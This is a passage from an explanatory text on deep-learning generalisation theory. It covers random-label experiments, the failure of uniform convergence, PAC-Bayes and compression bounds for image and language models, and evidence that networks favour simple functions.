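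The gap between training and test error is small with real labels and about 90 percentage points with random labels, so the experiment rules out any explanation based on a quantity that is the same for both. VC dimension is such a quantity. So is *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a family can match random labels on average, and which is close to its maximum for a family that fits them perfectly. The experiment also rules out explanations based on *uniform stability*, a limit on how much the trained network changes when one training example changes, whatever the labels are, because a uniformly stable procedure would have a small gap on random labels too.

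Zhang and colleagues separately tested explicit regularisation, which covers techniques that practitioners add to discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. With all of these techniques switched off, Inception V3 still classified 59.8 percent of ImageNet test images correctly, against 0.1 percent for guessing. Regularisation raised accuracy by about 18 points, but networks generalise without it.

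Two kinds of explanation remain possible. The first relies on properties of the trained network that may differ between real and random labels, such as the size of its weights. The second relies on how the labels relate to the inputs, since the photographs were the same in both cases.

### A case where uniform convergence fails

After 2017, many researchers tried to rescue uniform convergence by applying it only to the functions that training reaches, such as those with small weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the resulting bounds can grow with more training data even as test error falls. They trained five-layer networks on m examples from MNIST, updating the weights after every example. Test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), so ten times as much data cut it by a factor of 2.7. Two prominent bounds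 grew at least as fast as m^0.68, so the same increase in data raised them by a factor of at least 4.8. The problem was less severe when each update used more examples.

They then constructed a task on which every bound of this type fails. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label, and D coordinates of Gaussian noise. The learner is a linear classifier, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and predicts from the sign of the sum. It starts with all weights at zero and makes one pass over the m training examples.

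With the paper's choice of constants, the signal adds 4 to the total for a new input, in the direction of the correct label. The noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(m/D), which is about 1 if D = 1,000m. The classifier is then wrong on fewer than one new input in 10,000. For a training example, the weights also contain a copy of that example's noise, which adds about 32 in the correct direction.

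If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the signal and the label, the noise contributes about −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong. Yet the reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound has to cover nearly all datasets and all the functions that the learner returns on them, so it can't exclude such pairs of a classifier and a reversed dataset. It must allow for a gap of nearly 100 percent, even if we restrict it to functions that the learner returns and that have almost no generalisation error.

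The theorem requires D to be sufficiently larger than m and uses a distribution designed to show the effect, but Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a real network. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points. They left open whether uniform convergence might work for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

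The theorem also covers only two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error can be from generalisation error in either direction. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that in this example the error on the reversed dataset is too high, whereas a useful guarantee only has to exclude training errors that are too low. They add that one-sided uniform convergence also fails in some other problems, including a form of high-dimensional linear regression. So the result for classification is narrower than the paper's title suggests, but nearly all existing proof techniques are two-sided.

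### No bound is tight for every distribution

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) ask whether any bound can be *uniformly tight*, meaning close to the actual generalisation error for every learner and every distribution. They consider the *overparameterised* setting, in which the family of functions is so rich that no learner can do well on all its tasks. In their main quantitative result, the family has a large VC dimension d, the training set has at most d/2 examples, and some function in the family labels everything correctly.

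The proof compares two learners. Take d equally likely inputs that the family can label in every way, and choose a uniformly random target.

1. The first learner happens to favour the true target and returns it whenever it fits the training set, so its error is 0.
2. The second learner returns a random function that fits. It is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, and at least half of all inputs are unseen, so its error is about 1/4 or more.
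3. In both cases, the returned function is equally likely to be any function that fits. Someone who sees only the training set and the returned function therefore can't tell which learner produced it.
4. Any estimate of the error must then be wrong by about 1/8 or more for one of the two learners.

Gastpar and colleagues conclude that a bound that depends only on the family of functions, the training set and the returned function is far from tight for roughly half of the combinations of learner and task. They give the example of taking a collection such as MNIST as the whole input space and training on half of it. But their count gives equal weight to every labelling of the images, and nearly all labellings are patternless. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a bound is loose for images with their real labels, and they say that it doesn't determine whether a bound is tight in any particular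 case.

Even when a bound takes the learner into account, there is a trade-off between how well the learner does on some targets and how accurately its error can be estimated. Suppose each input is a list of d whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the label is the remainder when a weighted sum of them, with whole-number weights, is divided by 11. Any two different functions of this kind disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so a learner that returns one of them has an error of either 0 or about 0.91. Now suppose the learner favours a linear subspace of these functions and has fewer than d examples. It does well if the target is in that subspace, but it fails on other targets that could have produced the same training set. Gastpar and colleagues proved that any estimate of its error is wrong by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4, averaged over a suitable set of targets, which is hardly better than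 choosing between 0 and 0.91 by tossing a coin.

They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound state the distributions or learners for which it should be tight. The guarantee would still be valid for every distribution, but it would no longer be expected to be informative for every distribution.

### Weighting functions in advance

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the random-label experiments never called for a new theory. In his view, the mistake was to measure the size of the whole family of functions a model can represent, when generalisation depends on which of those functions are likely. He illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty on its coefficients that doubles with each power of x. The polynomial can fit pure noise, but on data with a simple pattern it uses mostly the low powers and generalises reasonably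 well. Wilson calls such a preference a *soft inductive bias* because it doesn't rule out any functions.

A small change to the proof for finite lists turns this idea into a bound. Instead of giving each function the same share of the failure probability δ, we give function h a share P(h)δ, where the weights P(h) add up to at most 1. The condition for h becomes e^(−2mt²) = P(h)δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ every function satisfies

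generalisation error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The weights P are called the *prior*. We have to fix them before seeing the training data, but they don't have to be true. If the prior gives little weight to the functions that training produces, the bound is loose but still valid.

Any way of storing functions as files supplies a prior, provided that no file is the beginning of another. A function whose file has L bits gets the weight 2^(−L), so ln(1/P(h)) becomes L ln 2, or about 0.69L. This term depends on how far we can compress the trained network, regardless of the number of functions or the number of weights in the network.

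*PAC-Bayes* ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) *bounds* extend this to learners that draw a function at random from a distribution Q. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, which measures how much Q departs from the prior. The divergence is small when many functions under the prior would do equally well, because Q then doesn't need to single one out.

The best compressed network for MNIST in Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, takes up only 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,040 bits. Marking where the file ends costs another 23 bits or so. With 60,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is

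√((3,063 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 120,000) ≈ 0.133,

or 13.3 percentage points. Lotfi and colleagues used a tighter version of the inequality and obtained 11.6 percent for the whole generalisation error, including the training error.

When the labels are random, the bound is useless. A list of 60,000 random digits takes about 199,000 bits, and almost no such list has a noticeably shorter description. Anyone with the images can recover the list from a network that fits it, so the network's file must be about as long as the list. The bound on the gap is then 107 percentage points. More data would not help, because the file would grow in proportion. The same formula, with the same prior, therefore separates real labels from random ones, which VC dimension cannot do.

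This is consistent with Gastpar and colleagues, who count PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior among those that can't be uniformly tight. A compression bound is loose for nearly all labellings, but it is informative for photographs with their real labels because networks that fit those labels are compressible. That compressibility depends on the data and the training procedure, and doesn't follow from the theorem.

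### Bounds for image networks

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous error bound for a deep network, 16.1 percent on a two-class version of MNIST. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) extended the approach to ImageNet by compressing networks, and obtained an error bound of 96.5 percent.

Lotfi and colleagues compress networks further by restricting training. They start from random weights and let training change them only along a limited number of random directions, which a short program can regenerate. Training sets one number per direction. They round these numbers to a few levels and store them with a code that uses fewer bits for the more common levels. Harder tasks need more directions and therefore longer files. The table shows their bounds on generalisation error, which hold with 95 percent confidence.

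| Dataset | Error when guessing | Prior fixed without any data | Prior from another dataset | Prior from part of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90% | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | – | 40.9% |

Wilson cites the 16.6 percent bound for CIFAR-10 as evidence that such bounds can be surprisingly tight. But Lotfi and colleagues warn against reading much into the last column. To get those bounds, they train a network on part of the training set, centre the prior on it, and compute the bound on the remaining examples. Almost all the learning takes place before the bound applies, so the result is close to an ordinary test on held-out data, which shows that the network works but doesn't explain why. The bounds in the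 third column cover all the learning, but the one for CIFAR-10 is 58.2 percent, far above the few percent error that good networks achieve.

The bounds respond to structure in the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, every bound rose to 100 percent. They also compared a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, with a fully connected network of the same size. On normal images, the convolutional network compressed better and had the better bound. When they shuffled the pixels, which destroys the local patterns the filters pick up, the convolutional network compressed worse than the fully connected one.

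### Bounds for language models

For language models, researchers have to bound the *loss*, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to each actual next word or word fragment (token). The loss has no upper limit, and neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the simple formula doesn't apply. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), the first non-vacuous bounds for language models treated whole documents as examples, and later ones treated tokens that way. Storing each weight in 4 bits also allowed that paper to set the previous record for models trained with about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently.

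*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) improved on this with a code that doesn't store the weights. It uses a teacher model that trains on real text and a student model that starts from a known state.

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate texts from an agreed random seed.
2. A selection rule picks one candidate in such a way that the chosen texts follow the teacher's distribution.
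3. The code records only the number of the chosen candidate. This takes few bits if teacher and student already agree.
4. The student trains on the chosen text, and the process repeats.

Anyone with the seed and the recorded numbers can rerun the process and recover the student exactly. The length of the code depends on how much the student had to learn from the teacher, not on how many weights the student has or how unpredictable the text is.

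Let C be the code length per training token, multiplied by ln 2, plus a small term for the confidence level. The bound then adds

C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C

to the training loss, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and Σ reflects how much the loss varies. With 4 bits per weight, 20 tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, C is 0.139, and the added terms come to about 2.0 even if we ignore Σ. For comparison, guessing tokens at random gives a loss of 10.8. Qiu and colleagues needed only about 1 bit per weight, which brings the added terms down to about 0.64.

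Their bound also tightens as models grow. In their experiments on text and small images, the code length per weight fell as a power of model size, excluding the smallest models. If this trend continues, the guaranteed gap will shrink to zero. Larger models even needed shorter total codes to reach the same loss, although Qiu and colleagues note that this is partly because decoding a larger model uses more computation. When they trained for several passes over the same 100 million tokens, the code grew faster than the training loss fell, and the bound was best after about one pass.

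Qiu and colleagues also used code length to compare datasets of 5 billion tokens each. Random strings and repeating strings both led to short codes because the model could learn little from either, even though random strings are the least predictable data. Images led to much longer codes, and text to the longest. This fits the idea that a bound becomes informative when the data contain regularities that the model can extract.

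### What the bounds leave unexplained

Most of these guarantees apply to a modified network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) objects that a bound for a compressed network may not hold for the original. Wilson replies that the compressed versions often perform nearly as well, so the bounds describe useful models. This is a fair defence of the bounds as certificates, but a weaker defence of them as explanations. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the noise weights gives a classifier with an excellent bound, but they proved that no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier. The code of Qiu and colleagues likewise gives a guarantee for the student but not for the teacher.

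A larger omission is that a compression bound doesn't predict whether training will find a network with a short file and a low training error. We can calculate the bound only after training, when we know both quantities, and it then guarantees that the network will generalise if both are small. With random labels, the same training procedure finds a network that we can't compress. Lotfi and colleagues also don't claim that a network must be compressible to generalise, so one that we can't compress may still do so.

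The bounds don't justify the choice of prior either. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that a PAC-Bayes bound on the generalisation gap doesn't change if we swap functions in the same way in both the prior and the learner's output. Under these bounds, a prior that favours bizarre functions is therefore as legitimate as one that favours short files. It gives looser bounds on photographs only because networks trained on photographs don't learn the functions it favours.

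The bounds do not explain why trained networks end up at compressible solutions. Wilson suggests that the weight settings that fit the data and generalise vastly outnumber those that fit but don't generalise, and that neural networks and naturally occurring data share a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity. A theorem that holds for every distribution cannot establish either claim, because both are about particular networks and particular data.

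## The view that networks favour simple functions and real targets are simple

Wilson's suggestion that networks and data share a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity is part of a view that two groups have developed in detail. One group, around the physicist Ard Louis at Oxford, includes Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Chris Mingard. The other consists of Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi, Keefer Rowan and Wilson at New York University. Both argue that a network favours simple functions before it has seen any data, and that most tasks people care about have simple targets. The explanation needs both claims, because a preference for simple functions would be useless if targets had no pattern, and a learner that treated all fitting functions alike would not benefit from simple targets.

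### The prior over functions

Before training, practitioners set a network's weights at random, and these weights define a function. The *prior over functions*, written P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. It depends on the network's design and the distribution of the random weights, but not on the training labels.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, estimated P(f) for a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. With 128 possible inputs, there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Some functions came up repeatedly, although if all were equally likely, even ten billion random networks would almost certainly compute ten billion different functions. The r-th most common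 function had a probability of about 1/(89r). If this formula also holds for functions too rare to observe, P(f) varies by about 39 orders of magnitude.

The common functions were all simple. To measure this, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 labels as a string and computed its Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the new patterns that appear as one reads through the string. The results fitted a bound of the form

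P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that a function can have.

The bound comes from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of Kolmogorov complexity. In outline, the reasoning is as follows.

1. Suppose a short program can describe the network's design and the distribution of its random weights.
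2. From that description, a computer could work out P(f) for every function and give the more probable functions shorter codewords. A standard code needs about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for f.
3. The description and the codeword together are a program that outputs f. The Kolmogorov complexity of f is therefore at most log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant.
4. Rearranging this gives the bound with a = 1. Other values of a allow for the use of an estimate in place of the true complexity.

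The bound implies that very probable functions must be simple, but not that simple functions are probable. A prior that gave every function the same probability would also satisfy it, and Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not prove that a bias exists. For a table of only 128 labels, the constant in step 3 could also be as large as the complexity itself. The evidence for the bias is therefore mainly experimental. In one experiment, they drew random weights for a larger network, a four-layer convolutional one, and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The more probable labellings were again simpler, this time as measured by the *critical sample ratio*, which estimates how densely the boundaries between classes run through the data.

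### Why the bias must offset the number of functions

About 2ᴷ functions have complexity K, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs. If each of these functions has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. If the bias towards simple functions is weaker than this, a random network will probably compute a complex function, because there are so many of them.

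An idealised example shows how much the strength of the bias matters. Suppose that 2ᴷ functions have complexity K, for K from 0 to 127, and that each has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−aK), where a is the strength of the bias. The target has complexity 30, and the training set contains 64 of the 128 inputs. A function unrelated to the target fits all 64 labels by luck about once in 2⁶⁴ cases, so the functions that fit by luck have a total prior probability of about 2⁻⁶⁴. A learner that samples from the prior until it finds a fitting function will probably return the target only if the target's prior probability is well above that total.

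| Strength of the bias (a) | Prior probability of the target | Compared with the lucky functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2⁻³⁷ | about 130 million times larger |
| 0.5 | about 2⁻⁸⁰ | about 80,000 times smaller |
| 0 (no bias) | 2⁻¹²⁸ | about 2 × 10¹⁹ times smaller |

With a = 0.5, the target is still about 4 × 10¹⁴ times as likely as any single function of the highest complexity, but there are so many complex functions that together they are more likely than the target. In this example, the target becomes more likely than all of them combined when a rises above about 0.67.

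P(f) can also serve as the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound. Let P(U) be the probability that a random network labels the whole training set correctly. For a learner that picks among the fitting functions in proportion to P(f), Valle Pérez and colleagues use the bound

−ln(1 − error) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Take 10,000 training examples with two classes, and δ = 0.05. If P(U) is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the error is at most 9.6 percent. For random labels, P(U) is on average 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which gives a bound of 50 percent, the same as guessing. The bound is therefore good when the network's initial bias already suits the labels, even if the chance of a random network fitting them is minute.

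### Weakening the bias in small networks

Networks that favour simple functions may generalise well for some other reason. Testing whether the bias is responsible requires changing it, which is difficult in most networks. ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, have almost the same prior whatever the scale of their random weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used networks with tanh units, which respond along an S-shaped curve. When the scale of the weights, σw, is large, these networks enter a chaotic regime in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The networks' bias towards simple functions then weakens.

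Mingard and colleagues compared two kinds of ten-layer tanh network, one with σw = 1, whose prior resembles that of a ReLU network, and one with σw = 8. The targets were again functions of seven bits. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, tested it on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. They also compared the networks with an unbiased learner that picks at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training set.

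The unbiased learner did no better than chance. On simple targets, the σw = 1 network had a much lower error than the σw = 8 network. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did poorly on the most complex ones. The σw = 1 network usually learned a function simpler than the target, and the σw = 8 network usually learned one more complex than the target.

The σw = 8 network still had a strong simplicity bias by ordinary standards. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. In the idealised example above, this corresponds to a ≈ 0.66, just on the side of the tipping point where complex functions dominate. Random networks with σw = 1 were spread almost evenly across levels of complexity, but nearly all those with σw = 8 computed complex functions, and training could not make up for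 this.

In another experiment with 100 training inputs, the researchers set a maximum complexity and discarded every solution above it, much as older methods restrict the family of functions. As they raised the maximum beyond the target's complexity, the unbiased learner's error grew in proportion. The σw = 1 network's error hardly changed, because it rarely found complex solutions anyway. Its preference for simple functions therefore worked as well as a strict limit on complexity. In 10,000 samples, it produced no solutions with a complexity above about 70, while the σw = 8 network produced none below about 70.

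Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the functions that training would find. A function with error rate ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which depends on the task but not on the network. For example, a function with 10 percent error fits 64 examples about once in 850 attempts. At each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target and multiplied the average by the prior probability of that level. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that networks learned, for both weight scales and for training sets of 32, 64 and 100 inputs.

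Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, proves a related theorem about learners that sample from the functions that fit the training data. If a function's prior probability falls as 1/rank^α with α below 1, and the training set is a fixed share of all inputs, the error on the remaining inputs stays above a fixed level, however large the problem. If P(f) is about 2⁻ᴷ, then α is about 1, because about 2ᴷ functions rank above a function of complexity K. This pattern is Zipf's law, and Mingard found it in random fully connected networks, convolutional networks, transformers and others.

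This holds even if the prior ranks functions in the best possible order, by their similarity to the target. When the training set contains half of all inputs, the formula gives a minimum error of about 10 percent for α = 0.75, but only about 0.2 percent for α = 0.9. A slightly weaker bias therefore adds little error in the best case. The σw = 8 network presumably did so badly because its bias was much weaker than required and ranked functions less well. A prior can also follow Zipf's law without enabling learning. Mingard gives the example of one that treats all inputs as interchangeable, and so contains no information about which inputs are alike.

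### Image networks and gradient training

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison with fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 training images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Test error rose with the scale of the initial weights and with the number of layers, both of which make the network more chaotic. On MNIST, random networks with larger weights also produced more complex labellings. When they randomised 25 or 50 percent of the training labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank, as it had for complex Boolean functions.

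These experiments are weaker evidence than the Boolean ones. There are too many possible labellings of the images to calculate what the prior predicts, so the argument relies on the similarity of the patterns. Larger initial weights might also harm generalisation in some other way, for example by making training less effective.

The theory also assumes that training picks each function that fits the training data with probability roughly proportional to P(f). In practice, gradient training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the errors, and many researchers credit this process with finding solutions that generalise. One can separate the effect of gradient training from that of P(f) by comparing trained networks with random networks that happen to fit the training set, which several theorems also cover. Drawing random networks until one fits thousands of labels would take far too long,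 so Mingard's thesis describes comparisons with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of random networks in the limit of infinite width.

In the main experiment, the networks had three layers of 1,024 units and learned a two-class version of MNIST from 10,000 images. The researchers collected about 100,000 solutions from each method and recorded how each solution labelled the same 100 test images. One labelling, which had a single error, accounted for about half of the solutions from each method. The average error rates were also close, at 1.88 and 1.61 percent. Gradient training and random sampling therefore produced much the same functions with similar frequencies, although the frequencies of rarer functions differed.

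The match was worse in other cases. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 had about the same accuracy as its Gaussian process but made different mistakes. The Gaussian process misclassified two test images about 75 percent of the time, while the trained network misclassified them about 5 percent. Mingard concludes that P(f) alone is not enough to understand generalisation here, because training changes the features the network extracts from images.

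He found another discrepancy in chaotic tanh networks on MNIST. With σw = 5, random solutions had an average error of 41 percent, while trained networks had about 10 percent. A majority vote over many random solutions would also have had an error of about 10 percent, so gradient training seems to have removed noise that individual random solutions contain. Weakening the initial bias therefore harms a trained network less than the theory predicts.

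Louis's group answers that the theory addresses only why networks with far more weights than examples generalise at all. The group treats how to improve a network that already generalises as a separate question, and says training methods may have a large influence there. This division is reasonable, since kernel methods also generalise well on standard datasets without learning features, but it narrows the claim. Louis says in an account of the research for the University of Oxford that the results are too broad to explain fully why some network designs outperform others on particular data.

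### Real labels and learned compression

The Oxford experiments vary the complexity of the target, but they don't measure how complex real targets are. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) estimate this by using trained networks as compression programs. If a sender and a receiver both have the images in a dataset, the sender can transmit the labels by sending a compressed classifier, followed by a code that corrects its mistakes. The code takes about log₂(1/p) bits for a label to which the classifier gives probability p. The combined length of the classifier and the code is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the labels, given the images.

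Listing the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 directly takes about 166,000 bits. If a classifier gave every correct label a probability of one half, encoding the labels using its predictions would take 50,000 bits, plus the size of the classifier's file. This would save space if the file were smaller than about 14.5 kilobytes. Goldblum and colleagues used the compression method of Lotfi and colleagues to compress the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of a varied collection of tabular datasets well below their direct size. Random labels can almost never be compressed this way, so the real labels were almost certainly not drawn uniformly at random.

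They also proved a no free lunch theorem in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Let n labels from C classes be uniformly random. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has a loss on these same labels of at least

ln C − (ln 2 / n)(K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c),

where K(p) is the length of the classifier's shortest description in bits and c is a small constant. The proof reverses the compression argument, since a classifier with a much lower loss would compress labels that are almost certainly incompressible.

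Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one concerns how well a classifier fits the labels it has seen. The theorem allows a classifier with a million-bit description to memorise 50,000 random labels, because the description has ample room for them. But with 100 million random labels and ten classes, the classifier's loss can be at most about 0.007 below 2.303, the loss from guessing. A classifier of this size that does clearly better on that many labels must have found a pattern in them.

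Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the same bias suits very different tasks by training a small convolutional network on tabular data, such as records for predicting airline delays or clicks on advertisements. They turned each record into an image by making every feature a pixel. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relation, so the network's design should be a handicap. The network still generalised well, and a compression bound accounted for most of its performance. Its bias is therefore useful outside vision, although this does not make the network the best choice for such data.

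Language models showed a similar preference. Goldblum and colleagues built number sequences from short formulas that used addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that produces it. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, similarly gives shorter programs more weight. Larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly than smaller versions did.

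GPT-3 could have acquired this preference from its training text, so the researchers also tested GPT-2 models with random weights. Each model generated a sequence of ten binary symbols, and they measured its complexity by the length of the shortest block whose repetition gives the sequence. The models were exponentially more likely to generate sequences with short repeating blocks, and could also predict the next symbol of such sequences. Training on text strengthened the preference. The experiment shows that some of the preference exists before training, although it only tested for repetition, which is one kind of simplicity.

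Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no free lunch theorems give no reason to design a special learner for each problem. They think a flexible learner with a mild preference for simplicity can replace many specialised ones. If a practitioner picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-out examples, the bound for finite lists implies, with 99 percent confidence, that thechosen model's error is underestimated by less than 3.4 percentage points. They also combined a network that does well on small image datasets with a larger one that does well on ImageNet, and added a penalty for relying on the larger one. The combination worked well on both small and large datasets.

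### Simple rules that networks fail to learn

All these experiments use a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. Valle Pérez and colleagues report that several other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for a function and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, also correlate with P(f). But the measures do not always agree, and the researchers leave open which best captures the regularities of real data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) argues that earlier measures of simplicity bias in trained networks need carefully controlled datasets, and proposes a measure based on frequency instead.

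How simple parity is depends heavily on the measure used. Parity is the rule that outputs 1 if an odd number of input bits are 1, and a short program can compute it for any number of bits. But in his thesis, Mingard also uses a simplified network whose first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each of these networks corresponds to a logical formula, a list of conditions joined by "or". The shortest formula of this kind for the parity of k bits has k × 2ᵏ⁻¹ terms, which is 32 for four bits and 448 for seven. Parity on many bits is therefore complex for this network and has a very low prior probability.

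Mingard trained the network on functions of seven bits with a random search that approximates sampling from the prior among fitting functions. It eventually learned the parity of up to four of the bits. On the parity of six or seven bits, its accuracy never rose above chance, and for seven bits it got worse with more training data. A likely reason is that changing any one of the seven bits reverses the label, so a learner that tends to give similar inputs the same label is systematically wrong. With 16 training inputs, an unseen input has on average about 0.9 training neighbours that differ from it in one bit. With 96, it has about 5.3, all with the opposite label.

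These failures are compatible with the theory, since no learner can beat chance on every target. But the parity result limits what "simple" can mean. If a rule with a very short program can be harder to learn than a patternless function, low Kolmogorov complexity alone does not make a target learnable. The target has to be simple by a measure that matches the network's bias.

### Whether one bias suits every task

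*Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the bias also depends on common network components such as ReLU units, residual connections (which let a layer's input bypass it) and layer normalisation (which rescales the activations in a layer). Using other components could weaken or remove the bias. ReLU networks were unusual in keeping it at every depth and weight scale. These results support the Oxford view that the architecture is an important source of the bias, but they also mean that not all neural networks have it.

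Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* whether the usual bias towards simple functions is the best one. They replaced ReLU with an activation function defined by about 50 adjustable points, and searched for the version that gave the best generalisation on each dataset. They then trained new networks with that function fixed. To measure a trained network's complexity, they added up how much its output changed as the input moved in a straight line from one training example to another.

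On four standard image classification datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the learned curves brought little or no improvement. A search that started from ReLU ended with a smooth curve much like GeLU, which is already in wide use. The usual bias therefore seems close to optimal for these tasks, which fits the theory.

The results changed when the network had to output the class of the same images as a number on a scale, such as 7 for a handwritten seven. Standard networks did worse at this, and the learned curves improved accuracy by allowing more complex functions. The images and the information in the labels were the same, so even the way the answer is encoded affects which bias is best. In tests on 16 tabular datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, and learned curves closed the gap. Some of these datasets favoured simple functions and others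 complex ones. A small change in a table, such as a different day of the week, can abruptly change the correct answer, which is rare in images.

These findings are compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' convolutional network generalising on tabular data, because a bias can beat guessing by a wide margin without being the best available. But they count against the stronger claim that one learner suits nearly everything. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) challenges that claim directly by applying a similar search to transformers. On small algorithmic tasks, the optimised transformers generalised better and learned faster, with training two to three times as fast on addition and nested arithmetic. Most of these benefits disappeared on other tasks, where many of the new designs did worse than a standard transformer.

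For English text and computer code, the improvements were small but carried over between datasets, so standard transformers are closer to the best design for language than for arithmetic. Goldblum and colleagues had already acknowledged that transformers cannot implement many simple algorithms, because they use a limited amount of computation on each input, and suggested that future designs might remove this limit. Teney and colleagues did not optimise one design for several algorithmic tasks at once, so it remains open whether a single network could do well on all of them.

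### How far real targets are known to be simple

When Valle Pérez and colleagues proposed the theory, they treated the simplicity of real targets as a plausible assumption. They cite, for example, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick's argument that the laws of physics tend to produce mathematically simple functions. The 2023 preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, also points to the low dimension of image datasets, but that is a property of the images, not of their labels.

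Louis's group also infers from the success of networks on many scientific problems that nature is simple. Using this inference to support the theory would be circular, because it assumes that networks succeed by favouring simple functions. Goldblum and colleagues' compression results avoid this circularity. If a short file reproduces the labels, their complexity is low however the file was made, even if the sender used another kind of classifier.

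But this evidence covers only the datasets tested, which people compiled expecting the inputs to predict the labels. It is a poor guide to how common simple targets are among all the tasks one might set a network. Compression also gives only one number for each dataset. Two sets of labels can compress equally well even if one depends on the shapes of objects and the other on a parity rule, and a network may learn only the first.

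## The view that theory must start from a model of the data

Because compressibility alone doesn't settle what a network can learn, some researchers think that to explain generalisation, we should first describe the patterns in real data and then work out what a network can learn from them. They can accept that networks prefer simple functions, but they argue that this preference explains little until we know which features of real data it suits.

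### The case against an arbitrary distribution

The philosophers Batterman and Woodward argue for this view in the case of image classification. Classical bounds, such as those based on VC dimension, restrict the family of functions but allow any data distribution, which Batterman and Woodward think is why the bounds are uninformative for large networks. But real images have the smooth regions, sharp edges and correlations among many pixels described earlier. Few pictures in standard datasets are also ambiguous between, say, a cat and a dog, so few lie near the boundary that the network has to find.

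Batterman and Woodward apply the same reasoning to a popular explanation of why networks generalise, that gradient training favours functions with a small norm (roughly, functions that change slowly). They find this plausible but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why slowly changing functions give the right labels. They answer that brightness in a photograph usually changes slowly within an object. On data without this property, the same preference might be useless.

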